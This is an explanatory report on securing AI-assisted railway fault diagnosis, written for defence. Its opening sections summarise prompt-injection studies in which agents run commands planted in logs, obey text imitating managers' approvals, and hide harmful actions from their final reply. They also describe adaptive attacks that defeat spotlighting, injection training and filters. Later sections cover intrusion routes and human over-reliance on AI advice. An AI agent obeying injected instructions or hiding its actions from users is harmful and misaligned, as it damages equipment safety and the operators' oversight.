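If an assistant only answers questions, an injected instruction can cause physical harm only if someone acts on the answer, but an agent can cause harm directly. An agent that opens and closes work orders could send a crew to the wrong machine or close a job that nobody has done. One that changes settings could raise an alarm limit, which would hide later faults on that machine as well as the present one. It is unclear whether the agents for Jarvis can change work orders or settings.

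The best measurements come from cloud computing. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to agents assigned to find and repair faults. When the agents could carry out repairs, the share of trials in which they ran the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. When Shah told them not to carry out any fixes, most models stopped completely, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials. Because an agent may act despite being told not to, a railway that wants only advice should give the software no way to change anything.

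*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks, a job that resembles maintenance control. The agent reads a ticket, log or procedure and chooses a tool, for example to fetch more logs or change a device's configuration. Three small models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack cases. Attacks that openly told the agent to skip the rules worked 67.5% of the time, while those that imitated a manager's approval, an emergency or a supplier's notice worked 97.5% of the time. Such imitations would be hard to spot in a railway's records, which are full of real approvals and urgent notices.

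More capable models resist better, at least on any single attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the agent marked an urgent email about a deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

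Even a 0.5% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Contestants could see the agent's conversation before writing the attack and its response afterwards, which a contractor could not. But some attacks worked on many models and tasks, so a contractor might be able to reuse someone else's. The organisers have since repeated the contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

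### Reminders, training and filters

Some defences try to make the model ignore hostile text. Shayoni and colleagues compared several of these with two that impose external limits on the agent. The table shows how often the agent still took an unsafe action with each defence.

| Defence | Crude attacks | Plausible attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 13% | 38% |
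| The same rules, with a reminder after the document | 11% | 33% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8% | 28% |
| Second model call that judges the action without seeing the document | 5% | 15% |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5% | 5% |
| Check against a separate approval record | 0% | 0% |

Spotlighting uses markers to show the model where untrusted text begins and ends. It helped some models much more than others. With the markers, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in about 1% of attack cases and Qwen 2.5 in 49%. An operator who changes the model behind an assistant would therefore have to test this defence again.

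The attacks in this comparison were fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers adapt to 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against getting a model to produce forbidden content. They used software that tried a wording, measured how close it came to succeeding and revised it. They also recruited more than 500 people to write attacks by hand. Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of known attacks, but it let through more than 95% of the adaptive software's attacks. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time, although their developers had mostly reported failure rates close to zero.

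Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power and detailed feedback because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A contractor who could plant only one note and couldn't see the assistant's answers would do much worse. The 95% figure therefore doesn't predict how often attacks on a railway would succeed, but it does show that spotlighting can't guarantee protection.

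Developers can also train a model to resist injection. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and both priority over text in documents. Nasr and colleagues tested related methods that train a model on examples of injection. Against one of them, MetaSecAlign, 2% of known attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adapted attacks. As with adversarial training for fault detectors, protection against the attacks used in training did not carry over to new ones, so training guarantees no upper limit on how often unfamiliar attacks succeed. It may still be worthwhile against unskilled attackers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of assistants that read security logs, reports that models in commercial use now largely resist what it calls direct injection patterns.

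A filter is separate software that scans text for injections before or after the model reads it, and it guarantees only that text matching its rules will not get through. Shah tried filters from the three largest cloud providers on the planted log entries, and they largely failed, with Microsoft's catching one of 32 and Google's catching none. The filters recognised the same commands when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log, so long technical records seem to hide injections well. In the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as an easy way to stop careless attackers. David C is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

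### Limits outside the model

The NCSC and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit body, currently advise assuming that some prompt injections will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. In August, OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection first again. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents. OWASP says few successful injections become public because security teams work hard to stop them. That may be true, but few attackers may have tried, or victims may not have noticed. The third risk on the list, up from sixth, is giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires.

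David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model, such as the approval check in the table. When an agent proposes a configuration change, ordinary software looks in a separate change-management system for an approval that matches the device, the change and the time. A claim of approval in a ticket has no effect because the software never reads the ticket. In all 30 tests of properly approved changes, the check let the change through, whereas the total ban blocked it.

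The approval check guarantees that no change covered by its rules goes ahead without a matching approval, however an injection is worded. The zero in the table follows largely from this design. The guarantee depends on attackers being unable to alter the approval records, which Shayoni and colleagues assumed they could not do. The approval check also examines only proposed changes, so it cannot catch an assistant that leaves the bolt check out of a written answer.

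A railway could also guard against omissions by separating commands from data in another way. Ordinary software would take the compulsory checks for each type of machine from an approved manual and print them beside the model's advice. The model could add checks or suggest an order but could not remove any. The bolt check would then always appear, provided the manual is right and the software has picked the right machine. Mohanty and colleagues describe a more general design in which one model turns documents into separate claims, another checks the claims against each other, and the model that writes the answer never receives the original text. An instruction addressed to that last model should not reach it, although a false claim might survive the checks.

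Narrow permissions prevent a manipulated agent from doing anything its account does not allow. David C passes on the rule that when a model reads someone's text, its permissions should drop to what that person may do. The contractor may file reports but may not change alarm limits, so an agent that has read the contractor's note should not be able to change them either. The rule is strict in practice, because an assistant that reads notes from six contractors and a manufacturer could do only what every one of them may do, which might be little more than answering questions. Even with those limits, a manipulated assistant could still leave the bolt check out of an answer.

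Source citations let an engineer trace a statement to its source. If the assistant cites the contractor's note as the reason for a step, the engineer can open the note and find the planted sentence. But citations don't reveal a check that the assistant left out, and they can accurately cite a forged bulletin. If the software attaches the citation, the passage was certainly retrieved, but it may still be false or the answer incomplete. If the model writes the citation, even retrieval is uncertain, because models can make up references.

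Requiring human approval prevents an agent from acting until somebody agrees, as long as it has no other way to act. How much this protects depends on what that person sees. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to read only an agent's final reply, and that the full record of its steps is usually too long to inspect. In the contractor case, an engineer who sees only the four proposed checks has no reason to be suspicious, but showing the manual's five checks beside them would make the missing bolt check obvious.

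## How could an intruder gain access to the system?

An intruder who can log in with the right permissions can defeat a diagnostic system without deceiving its model. Suppose the software raises an alarm when a point machine's motor current passes 2.3 amperes, and the machine stalls at 3.0. If the intruder raises the alarm limit to 3.5, the model still measures the current correctly, but the machine stalls without an alarm. The intruder could also delete readings, close a work order or switch off the monitoring unit. An intruder could reach a diagnostic system by the same routes as in the cases below, although none of those cases was an attack on machine learning.

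The table shows what each route would typically offer. The details depend on the permissions that a railway grants.

| Route | Could read | Could alter | Could switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen engineer's account | Fault histories, manuals, alarms | Repair records, sometimes alarm limits | Individual alerts |
| Remote-maintenance link | Live readings, device settings | Calibration, sometimes control programs | The monitoring unit, sometimes the equipment |
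| Data port on a train | Messages on the on-board network | Readings before they leave the train | Sensors, the unit that sends their data |
| Cloud administrator's account | The whole database | Records, models, other people's permissions | The whole service |
| Software update | Whatever the device handles | How the device measures and reports | Every device that installs the update |
| Supplier's staff | Data from several operators | Anything the contract gives them access to | The service for every customer |

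Staff may not notice that someone has switched off a monitor, because a monitor on a healthy machine also raises no alarms. If each monitor sends a short message every few minutes, even when it detects no fault, staff can tell the two apart.

### Stolen and guessed passwords

Attackers try passwords on almost any login page they can find. In 2015 the HoneyTrain Project set up a decoy train control system and counted 2,745,267 login attempts in six weeks, or about 45 a minute, according to the incident list by Ibadah and colleagues. Four attempts succeeded and reached the screen an operator would have used to control the trains. Only about one attempt in 690,000 succeeded, but attackers can use software to make that many with little effort.

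Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key, so an attacker who has only the password can't get in. The protection fails if an employee approves a login that an attacker started, if the help desk resets the second factor for a caller posing as an employee, or if malware takes over a session after the login. It also doesn't suit trackside units, where nobody is present to enter a code. These units need their own cryptographic keys, and a technician has to change the factory password before installing them.

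Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the access that its owner's job requires. An engineer investigating faults needs to see the alarm limits but rarely needs to change them. If 300 people can see the limits but only 5 can change them, a thief who steals one of their accounts at random has a 1.7% chance of being able to change a limit. A determined intruder would look for those five people, so the railway should also require a second person to approve each change from a separate account.

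### A remote link into a Polish power plant

An attack in the energy sector shows how an intruder can move from one site to another. On 29 December 2025, attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water-treatment system at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Operators restored the plant before any customer lost heat or electricity. Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026) summarises the investigation by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team.

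The attackers first broke into a wind farm substation, where the remote-access login was open to the internet and required no second factor. A mobile router there connected to a private network that the local grid company had set up to isolate equipment at many sites. Devices on this network could still reach one another, and the attackers found a small industrial computer at the heating plant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN*, the computer still had its factory password. The attackers used it to reach the plant's OT network, where they stopped three controllers and set a password that prevented staff from restarting them.

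Railways have good reason to use private mobile networks too, because their monitoring units may be spread along hundreds of kilometres of track. A private network prevents the public from connecting directly, but it doesn't necessarily protect the devices on it from each other.

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only specified traffic between them. If 500 monitoring units share an open network, someone who takes over one unit can try to break into the other 499. If each unit can communicate only with a central server, the intruder has to break into the server first. CERT Polska recommends isolating devices this way, treating a private mobile network as untrusted and separating it from the OT network. Even with these measures, the server would accept false readings from the unit the intruder controls.

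The attackers had to exploit several weak points in a row. A second login factor at the wind farm, isolation between devices on the mobile network, or a new password at the heating plant might have stopped them. They might have found another way in, but it would have taken more work and given staff more time to notice.

### What a one-way link prevents

An intruder who takes over a firewall can change the rules it uses to control traffic. A one-way link, also called a data diode, physically limits traffic to one direction. In an optical version, the equipment side has only a light transmitter and the office side has only a receiver, so no data can travel back along the link.

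Suppose a railway puts such a link between the equipment room beside a junction and its office network. An intruder who takes over the diagnostic server or the chatbot can't send a command, a new setting or malware back to the monitoring unit through the link. They can still read all the data that reaches the office and falsify the diagnosis there.

The link also cannot ensure that incoming data is accurate. If a point machine draws 2.6 amperes but someone has changed the unit's calibration so that it reports 2.0, the link delivers the false reading unchanged. It would also deliver readings from a displaced sensor or, if the railway sent notes by this route, the contractor's fault note with its planted instruction. Only a separate measurement could show that the motor was drawing 2.6 amperes; a digital signature on each reading would not reveal the error.

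One-way links also have practical drawbacks. The receiver can't ask for a lost message again, so the sending unit has to number its messages and repeat them. If 1% of messages are lost at random and the unit sends each one three times, about one in a million never arrives. Settings and software updates can't reach the unit through the link, so a technician must bring them on a laptop or memory stick, or the railway must open a second connection. Either could give an intruder another way in. An AI agent also couldn't adjust trackside settings through such a link, which some railways may see as an advantage.

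### Ports on trains and open radio links

Passenger trains carry computers through public places, where an intruder might open an equipment cabinet and connect to a data port. The intruder may then be able to read messages on the on-board network or send false ones. Ibadah and colleagues identify weaknesses in MVB and CAN, two protocols that on-board equipment uses to communicate. A basic CAN message, for example, carries no proof of its sender, so a computer that receives a normal bearing temperature can't verify that the message came from the bearing's sensor.

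Operators can lock cabinets, disable unused ports and fit alarms to the doors. Britain's government published cybersecurity guidance for train buyers in March 2026, but existing trains also have ports. In the parliamentary answer *Rolling Stock*, junior transport minister Mather (2026) said that operators and owners are responsible for securing them.

An attacker can reach a radio link without opening a cabinet. On many American freight trains, a device on the last wagon reports brake pressure to the locomotive and can apply the brakes on command. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the link does not properly verify who sends these commands, so someone else with a radio could forge them. Help Net Security's *Attackers test the limits of railway cybersecurity*, which dates the advisory to 2024, reports that the equipment needed would cost less than $500. An attacker might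 trigger the emergency brakes or cause the brake system to fail.

The advisory describes a weakness and does not report an attack on a train in service. The flaw gives no access to maintenance records or to a railway's internal network. Segmenting that network would not fix the flaw, because anyone within radio range can transmit commands. The remedy is to make the receiving device check that each command comes from its own locomotive, which means replacing or changing equipment on many trains.

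### Equipment that stays in service for 30 years

The first report of the American radio flaw dates from 2012, and Help Net Security expects no fix before 2027. Those 15 years are half the working life of much railway equipment. Ibadah and colleagues say manufacturers need to rethink a product's architecture about every five years to keep it adequately protected for 30 years. A train delivered in 2026 and retired in 2056 would need about five such revisions, and its supplier might stop issuing updates or go out of business long before it retired.

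Operators can protect some old monitoring units without replacing them by putting a newer device in front to check who is sending commands and to encrypt the readings. This doesn't stop someone who connects behind the new device, so locks on cabinets matter more for old equipment than for new. A one-way link is often suitable too, because many old units only have to report readings. When operators buy new equipment, they can require the supplier to update it for its whole service life, or to hand over the documentation another company would need to take over the updates.

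Another option is to add a system that monitors for attacks. Spider's Web's *Cichy anioł stróż w kabinie maszynisty. Rewolucyjny system w polskich pociągach* (2026) describes RailGuard Sentinel, which Polish scientists and engineers developed to protect a train's control, communication and diagnostic systems from cyberattacks. Monitoring systems in general can flag commands that an old device would execute without question, for example when a command arrives at an unusual time. They are less likely to detect a false temperature reading within the normal range.

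### Software updates and the Newag dispute

An intruder who replaces the software in a monitoring unit can change how it measures and what it reports, including the regular messages that show it is working. This is harder if the supplier signs each update with a secret key and the device installs only files with a valid signature. Signing stops an outsider from altering an update on its way to the train, but it doesn't help if the outsider steals the key or breaks into the supplier's systems and changes the update before it is signed. It also doesn't prevent a supplier from including a function that its customer doesn't want. Security researchers accuse the Polish manufacturer Newag of doing this, which Newag denies.

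The dispute began when several of Newag's Impuls trains would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, serviced them for the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie. Notes from Poland reports that SPS found no sign of an error, and that its contractual penalties eventually reached 2 million złoty (€462,000). The operator sent trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found them to be working. According to RAILTARGET, more than half of the trains were out of service, so the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements.

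SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software. In late 2023 the group alleged that the software contained hidden conditions for locking the trains. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), which is openly critical of Newag, describes two of these conditions. One allegedly counted the days a train had stood still, and the other used GPS to recognise independent workshops. The article also says trains displayed messages about supposed breakdowns. If the allegations are true, ordinary programmed rules gave maintenance staff a false diagnosis.

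Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) argues that the company can't be responsible for anomalies caused by hackers' unauthorised interference. Dragon Sector says it never changed the trains' software, and in a statement quoted by Railway Technology it said that nobody could update the software remotely. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that Newag has conceded that Dragon Sector did not modify the software. This concession weakens Newag's argument about interference, but it doesn't prove that the alleged locks existed or that Newag wrote them.

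Newag sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector. According to Spider's Web, it is demanding more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million złoty in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. The Warsaw case opened in August 2024. Krechetov and Savenkova reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the trains' downtime.

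Newag's cases were still pending in May 2026, when the company told the Polish news agency PAP that an independent audit had not confirmed the alleged mechanisms. wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* reports that Newag commissioned this audit itself, so an examination by a court-appointed expert would carry more weight. As of early October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the locks existed. A court in Tarnów rejected Newag's separate suit against Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who had raised the matter. However, wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!* reports that the court relied on her parliamentary immunity, so the decision is not evidence about the software.

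In March 2024, Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing a regional contract for 17 Newag trains, including technical solutions the company may have used, according to the bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak* reports that an investigation into the breakdowns was still open in May 2026 and that no Newag employee had been charged.

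In such a dispute, a signature could show whether someone had altered the software after delivery, but not whether the manufacturer had built in a lock. A buyer can protect itself better by keeping a copy of every version it receives, reserving the right to have independent experts inspect the software, and demanding a list of every condition that can stop the train. RAILTARGET reports that Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system" that did not appear in 20,000 pages of documentation.

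### Suppliers and cloud services

A railway can also lose a service because its supplier has to switch it off. On 29 October 2022, all trains run by the Danish operator DSB stopped for several hours after an attack on Supeo, a railway software supplier. DSB told Reuters that criminals had broken into Supeo's testing environment. Supeo shut down its servers, and drivers lost an app that showed them speed limits and track works. Reports at the time described no intrusion into DSB's own systems, signalling or trains.

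The same could happen to a diagnostic service in the cloud, although losing it would rarely stop trains immediately. The railway would receive no new warnings, and developing faults could go unnoticed until the service returned. An operator that had reduced its site inspections, as JR East plans to do in its trial, would have fewer other ways to find these faults. It could prepare by keeping records of recent alarms and copies of manuals on a separate computer and deciding which machines to inspect by hand.

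Other supplier breaches have exposed data or disrupted passenger services. In September 2025 LNER told customers that someone had gained access to files held by one of its suppliers. The files contained contact details and information about past journeys, but no passwords or payment data. The same month, ransomware at the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace disrupted check-in software at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports, so staff had to check in passengers by hand. The attack did not affect aircraft control. A breach at one operator can also concern another with linked systems, as it did for Renfe when intruders stole data from Adif in September 2026.

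Sometimes people misuse access they are entitled to have. In September 2024, Wi-Fi users at British railway stations saw anti-Islamic messages, though Help Net Security reports that no passenger data was compromised. Telent, which provided the Wi-Fi, said the change came from a legitimate administrator account at another supplier, Global Reach. Police arrested a Global Reach employee. Multi-factor login offers little protection against someone who can pass all its checks.

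An operator can give each member of a supplier's staff a named account with access only to the equipment they maintain. It can keep the remote link closed until an engineer opens it for an agreed job, and close it afterwards. For a cloud service, it can let one group change models and another delete backups, so that a single stolen account can't do both. The contract should require the supplier to report a breach quickly, because otherwise the operator may keep relying on altered records.

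### Keeping a record of the intrusion

Maintenance work was under way at the Polish heating plant on the day of the attack, so staff at first assumed that the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. Help Net Security reports that CERT Polska considered an attack because it knew of similar events elsewhere. The investigation took more than three months, partly because the attackers had damaged the industrial computer so badly that a laboratory could recover nothing from it. Logs from the wind farm's mobile router survived and showed that the attackers had logged in repeatedly during December.

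CERT Polska recommends collecting logs centrally, so that an intruder who wipes one device doesn't also erase the evidence. Tamper-evident logs add protection against someone who edits an entry instead of deleting everything. One method calculates a short fingerprint for each entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function whose result changes completely if any part of its input changes. Suppose entry 40 records that someone raised an alarm limit from 2.3 to 3.5 amperes. If an intruder later changes the 3.5 to 2.5, the fingerprints of entry 40 and all later entries no longer match.

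An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate all these fingerprints. To guard against this, the railway can copy the latest one to a separate system every minute. The intruder could then rewrite at most the last minute of the log without leaving a mismatch. An intruder using an engineer's stolen account would still appear in the log under the engineer's name, so investigators would have to compare the entry with shift rosters and the agreed times for remote work. At the heating plant, a separate record of what the contractor's engineers had done that day might have shown much sooner that they were not to blame.

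## Can engineers and independent checks catch a false diagnosis?

Most of the attacks described so far leave an engineer with a false diagnosis or none at all. The engineer can prevent harm only if they have some way to tell that the diagnosis is wrong and enough time to use it. Operators and suppliers usually answer that a person still makes the decision, as STRIDES does for Jarvis and, in aviation, ST Engineering does for AI-PASS, a system that inspects and sorts aircraft parts. This establishes who is accountable for the decision, but it does not ensure that the engineer has the means or time to detect a false diagnosis.

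Lefebvre-Renard, Lebe and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical. This limits the harm an unnoticed error can do, although a missed bearing fault can still derail a train.

### How often people accept wrong advice

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, distinguishes two errors it causes. An error of commission is following wrong advice, for example by taking apart a healthy point machine. An error of omission is missing a problem that the software did not flag.

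Little of the evidence comes from maintenance. *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024) found no earlier study of how technicians work with diagnostic systems during repairs. In its experiment, students repaired a model of a machine's sensor circuit. Five of the 15 who used an AI tool replaced at least one sound part, compared with three of the 15 who used a fault tree, a chart that leads from a symptom to its possible causes. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment did not test wrong advice. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas and Chasparis, 2024) found that AI support in a simulated chemical control room reduced operators' perceived workload and made them more aware of the situation. Neither result shows how often technicians or operators would follow a false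 diagnosis.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant test. Workers in a Siemens electronics factory looked for defects in 200 product photographs, each shown with a picture of a faultless product and an AI quality score. They overruled 86.4% of the wrong scores, but also some correct ones. On average they did worse than the AI would have done alone, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on sound and defective products) of 88.6% against 95.6%.

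Other experiments give much worse results. In education, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when an AI label was wrong, experienced tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. Some of these people would have been wrong without any advice, however. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only correct first judgements that become wrong after the advice. It also finds that studies conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias, which matters for crews who work at night to tight deadlines.

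Evidence suggests that automation bias is smaller among experts doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result. In a military identification task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. That experiment tested only errors of commission (following wrong advice), so it does not show whether people notice a fault that the software fails to report.

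### Do explanations and citations help?

Senoner and colleagues gave some of the factory workers a heatmap showing where in the photograph the AI had detected a possible defect. They repeated the experiment with radiologists. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice based on several kinds of data. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested written explanations on 308 members of the public who answered factual questions with a chatbot's help.

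| Experiment | Task | Wrong advice accepted without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | Factory inspection | 14% | 3% |
| Senoner and colleagues | Chest X-rays (medicine) | 42% | 49% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Decisions with mixed-data advice | 60% | 62% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Factual questions | 78% | 83% |

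The rates in different rows are not comparable, partly because the factual questions were ones that most people get wrong. Still, explanations clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong advice only in the factory. A likely reason, from earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. A factory worker who looks at the marked spot can see at once whether a component is missing. But if a tool explains an alarm by pointing to a rise in motor current, the engineer can only look at the same curve, which may be false.

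Citations helped somewhat more. In the chatbot experiment, when a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources reduced agreement from 78% to 68%, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. The sources were mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding the error. A forged bulletin would not help an engineer in this way. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted an answer with one citation about as much as an answer with five, which suggests that they did not weigh the amount of evidence.

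Changing the working procedure may do more to help staff catch false diagnoses than giving them longer explanations. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before they see it. A controller could therefore enter a likely cause before the software displays its own. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that questions from the AI helped people distinguish correct from incorrect suggestions, whereas visual explanations had no significant effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. A railway therefore encourages engineers to accept a diagnosis if they can do so with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

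### When most alarms are false

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 point machines every week, which makes 52,000 checks a year, and 50 of these checks precede a failure. The tool detects 80% of the 50, which gives 40 true alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the other 51,950 checks produce about 520 false alarms, so only 40 of the 560 alarms, or 7%, are true. An attacker who raises the false-alarm rate to 3% reduces that share to about 2.5%.

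A crew with three hours a night on the track has 21 hours a week. The last row of the table is based on an assumed 45 minutes to check each alarm, including the walk.

| | 1% false-alarm rate | 3% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms a year | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms a year | About 520 | About 1,560 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 7% | 2.5% |
| Alarms a week | 11 | 31 |
| Crew time needed a week | 8 hours | 23 hours |

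At 1%, one crew can check every alarm and still have 13 hours a week for repairs. At 3%, the same crew would spend all its time checking alarms and still fall behind by two or three a week. Someone would then have to choose which alarms to ignore. If they ignored half at random, they would miss 20 real faults a year, even though the attacker had not hidden any of them.

These figures depend heavily on how rare failures are. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports 24 true and 3 false alarms on simulated aircraft engines, so 89% of its alarms were true, even though its false-alarm rate was 4%, four times the rate in the first column. The share of true alarms was high because 25 of the 100 engines were close to failure, a far higher proportion than in a real fleet.

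Data from real lorries look more like the railway example. Dimidov (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X in Heavy-Duty Scania*, trained a model to sort lorries by how soon a component would fail. In the test, the model put 51 of the 60 most urgent cases in the right class, along with 2,928 healthy ones. Fewer than 2% of the cases it put in that class belonged there. An operator might accept this if a breakdown costs far more than a check and it has enough staff to do the checks.

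*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) found that participants in a simulated drone-monitoring task followed alarms less often when the aid tended to give false ones. Ignoring an alarm that is true one time in 40 can be reasonable. An attacker who causes false alarms could also lead staff to raise the alarm limit to reduce their number, which would hide real faults.

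### Why hidden faults are harder to catch

An invented fault gives someone a reason to check. The crew opens the machine and finds it healthy, just as an inspection at Lancaster established that the bridge was intact. A hidden fault produces no alarm or work order, so the engineer has no decision to make. AI-PASS has a similar limit. It refers parts it can't verify to a human inspector, but a part it wrongly accepts would presumably go into the bin of good parts without human inspection.

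The number of alarms won't reveal the problem either. If an attacker hides half of the 40 true alarms, the total falls from 560 to 540 a year, or from 10.8 to 10.4 a week. Normal weekly variation is much larger. By contrast, nobody could overlook a rise from 11 alarms a week to 31.

Engineers could review the checks that raised no alarm. Reviewing all of them, about 51,440 a year, would take 71 hours at five seconds each, roughly the Siemens workers' speed. That is manageable, but only 10 of these checks precede a failure, or 30 after the attack, and the engineers would be looking at the falsified curves.

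Experience may also mislead staff about when to trust the system. In Jackson and colleagues' experiment, misses and false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts, but the design made both kinds of error equally noticeable. On a railway, staff learn of most false alarms within days, while a missed fault may stay hidden for months. They are therefore likely to become suspicious of alarms long before they suspect that the system is missing faults.

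The number of failures that came without a warning is useful to track. In the example, it would rise from 10 to 30 a year if crews fixed every fault they were warned about. That is two or three a month instead of less than one, so the increase would become clear only after several months of breakdowns.

### Checks that do not use the model's answer

A second sensor of a different type can expose a false reading before anything breaks. Suppose a point machine's motor draws 2.6 amperes but its monitoring unit reports a normal 2.0. Since force and current rise together, a force sensor on the rod that moves the rails would measure about 30% more force than usual, and the mismatch would show that one of the readings is wrong.

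The railway must also decide what to do when the sensors disagree. If the force sensor also detects 80% of faults and has a 1% false-alarm rate, and the two sensors make errors independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only if both sensors raise an alarm | 32 | 5 | Silence one sensor to hide a fault |
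| Act if either sensor raises an alarm | 48 | About 1,030 | Trigger one sensor to invent a fault |

The first rule almost eliminates false alarms but makes faults easier to hide. As a compromise, the operator could send a crew the same night if both sensors raise an alarm, and inspect the machine within a few weeks if only one does.

Plausibility checks compare readings with what is physically possible. A motor that has just moved the rails must have drawn some current, and a bearing on a moving train should not stay colder than the air around it. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a language model flagged negative flow rates and temperatures in the wrong order. Ordinary software could apply the same rules more predictably. Such checks catch broken sensors and clumsy falsification, but a false current reading of 2.0 amperes would pass because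 it is physically possible.

A fixed alarm limit in a separate device protects against slow poisoning because, unlike a regularly reset baseline, it doesn't move with the readings. The limit still has to be low enough, and someone has to act on the alarm.

The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 shows that a warning can come too late even with accurate sensors and no attacker. A healthy wheel bearing is usually 20–25°F warmer than the surrounding air, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024). One trackside detector measured a difference of 103°F. The next, 19 miles later, measured 253°F and alerted the crew, but the train derailed. PBS reported that a single analyst was monitoring all of the railroad's detectors that night and did not see the first alert. The railroad's rules would not have required action anyway, because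 only one reading was high. If the bearing heated up evenly, the difference passed 150°F about six miles after the first detector and 13 miles before the next. A lower limit for alerting the crew would not have helped unless it was below 103°F or there was another detector in between.

### When two checks share a weakness

Two checks are independent only if whatever makes one wrong does not affect the other. Suppose half of the motor-current tool's 520 false alarms occur because cold weather stiffens the grease. The force sensor will also raise an alarm in these cases, because the machine really is harder to move. The rule that requires both alarms then produces about 260 false alarms instead of 5, and only 11% of its alarms are true.

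An attacker looks for points that separate checks share. Current and force sensors measure different things, but if both send their readings through the same unit in the equipment room, someone who controls that unit can falsify both.

| Two checks | What could make both wrong |
|---|---|
| Two current sensors on one motor | The same wrong calibration file |
| Diagnostic model and fixed alarm limit | The same false reading |
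| Alarm and repair history in one database | The same stolen administrator's account |
| Two engineers at different desks | The same false curve on both screens |
| Supplier's software and supplier's inspector | The same commercial interest |

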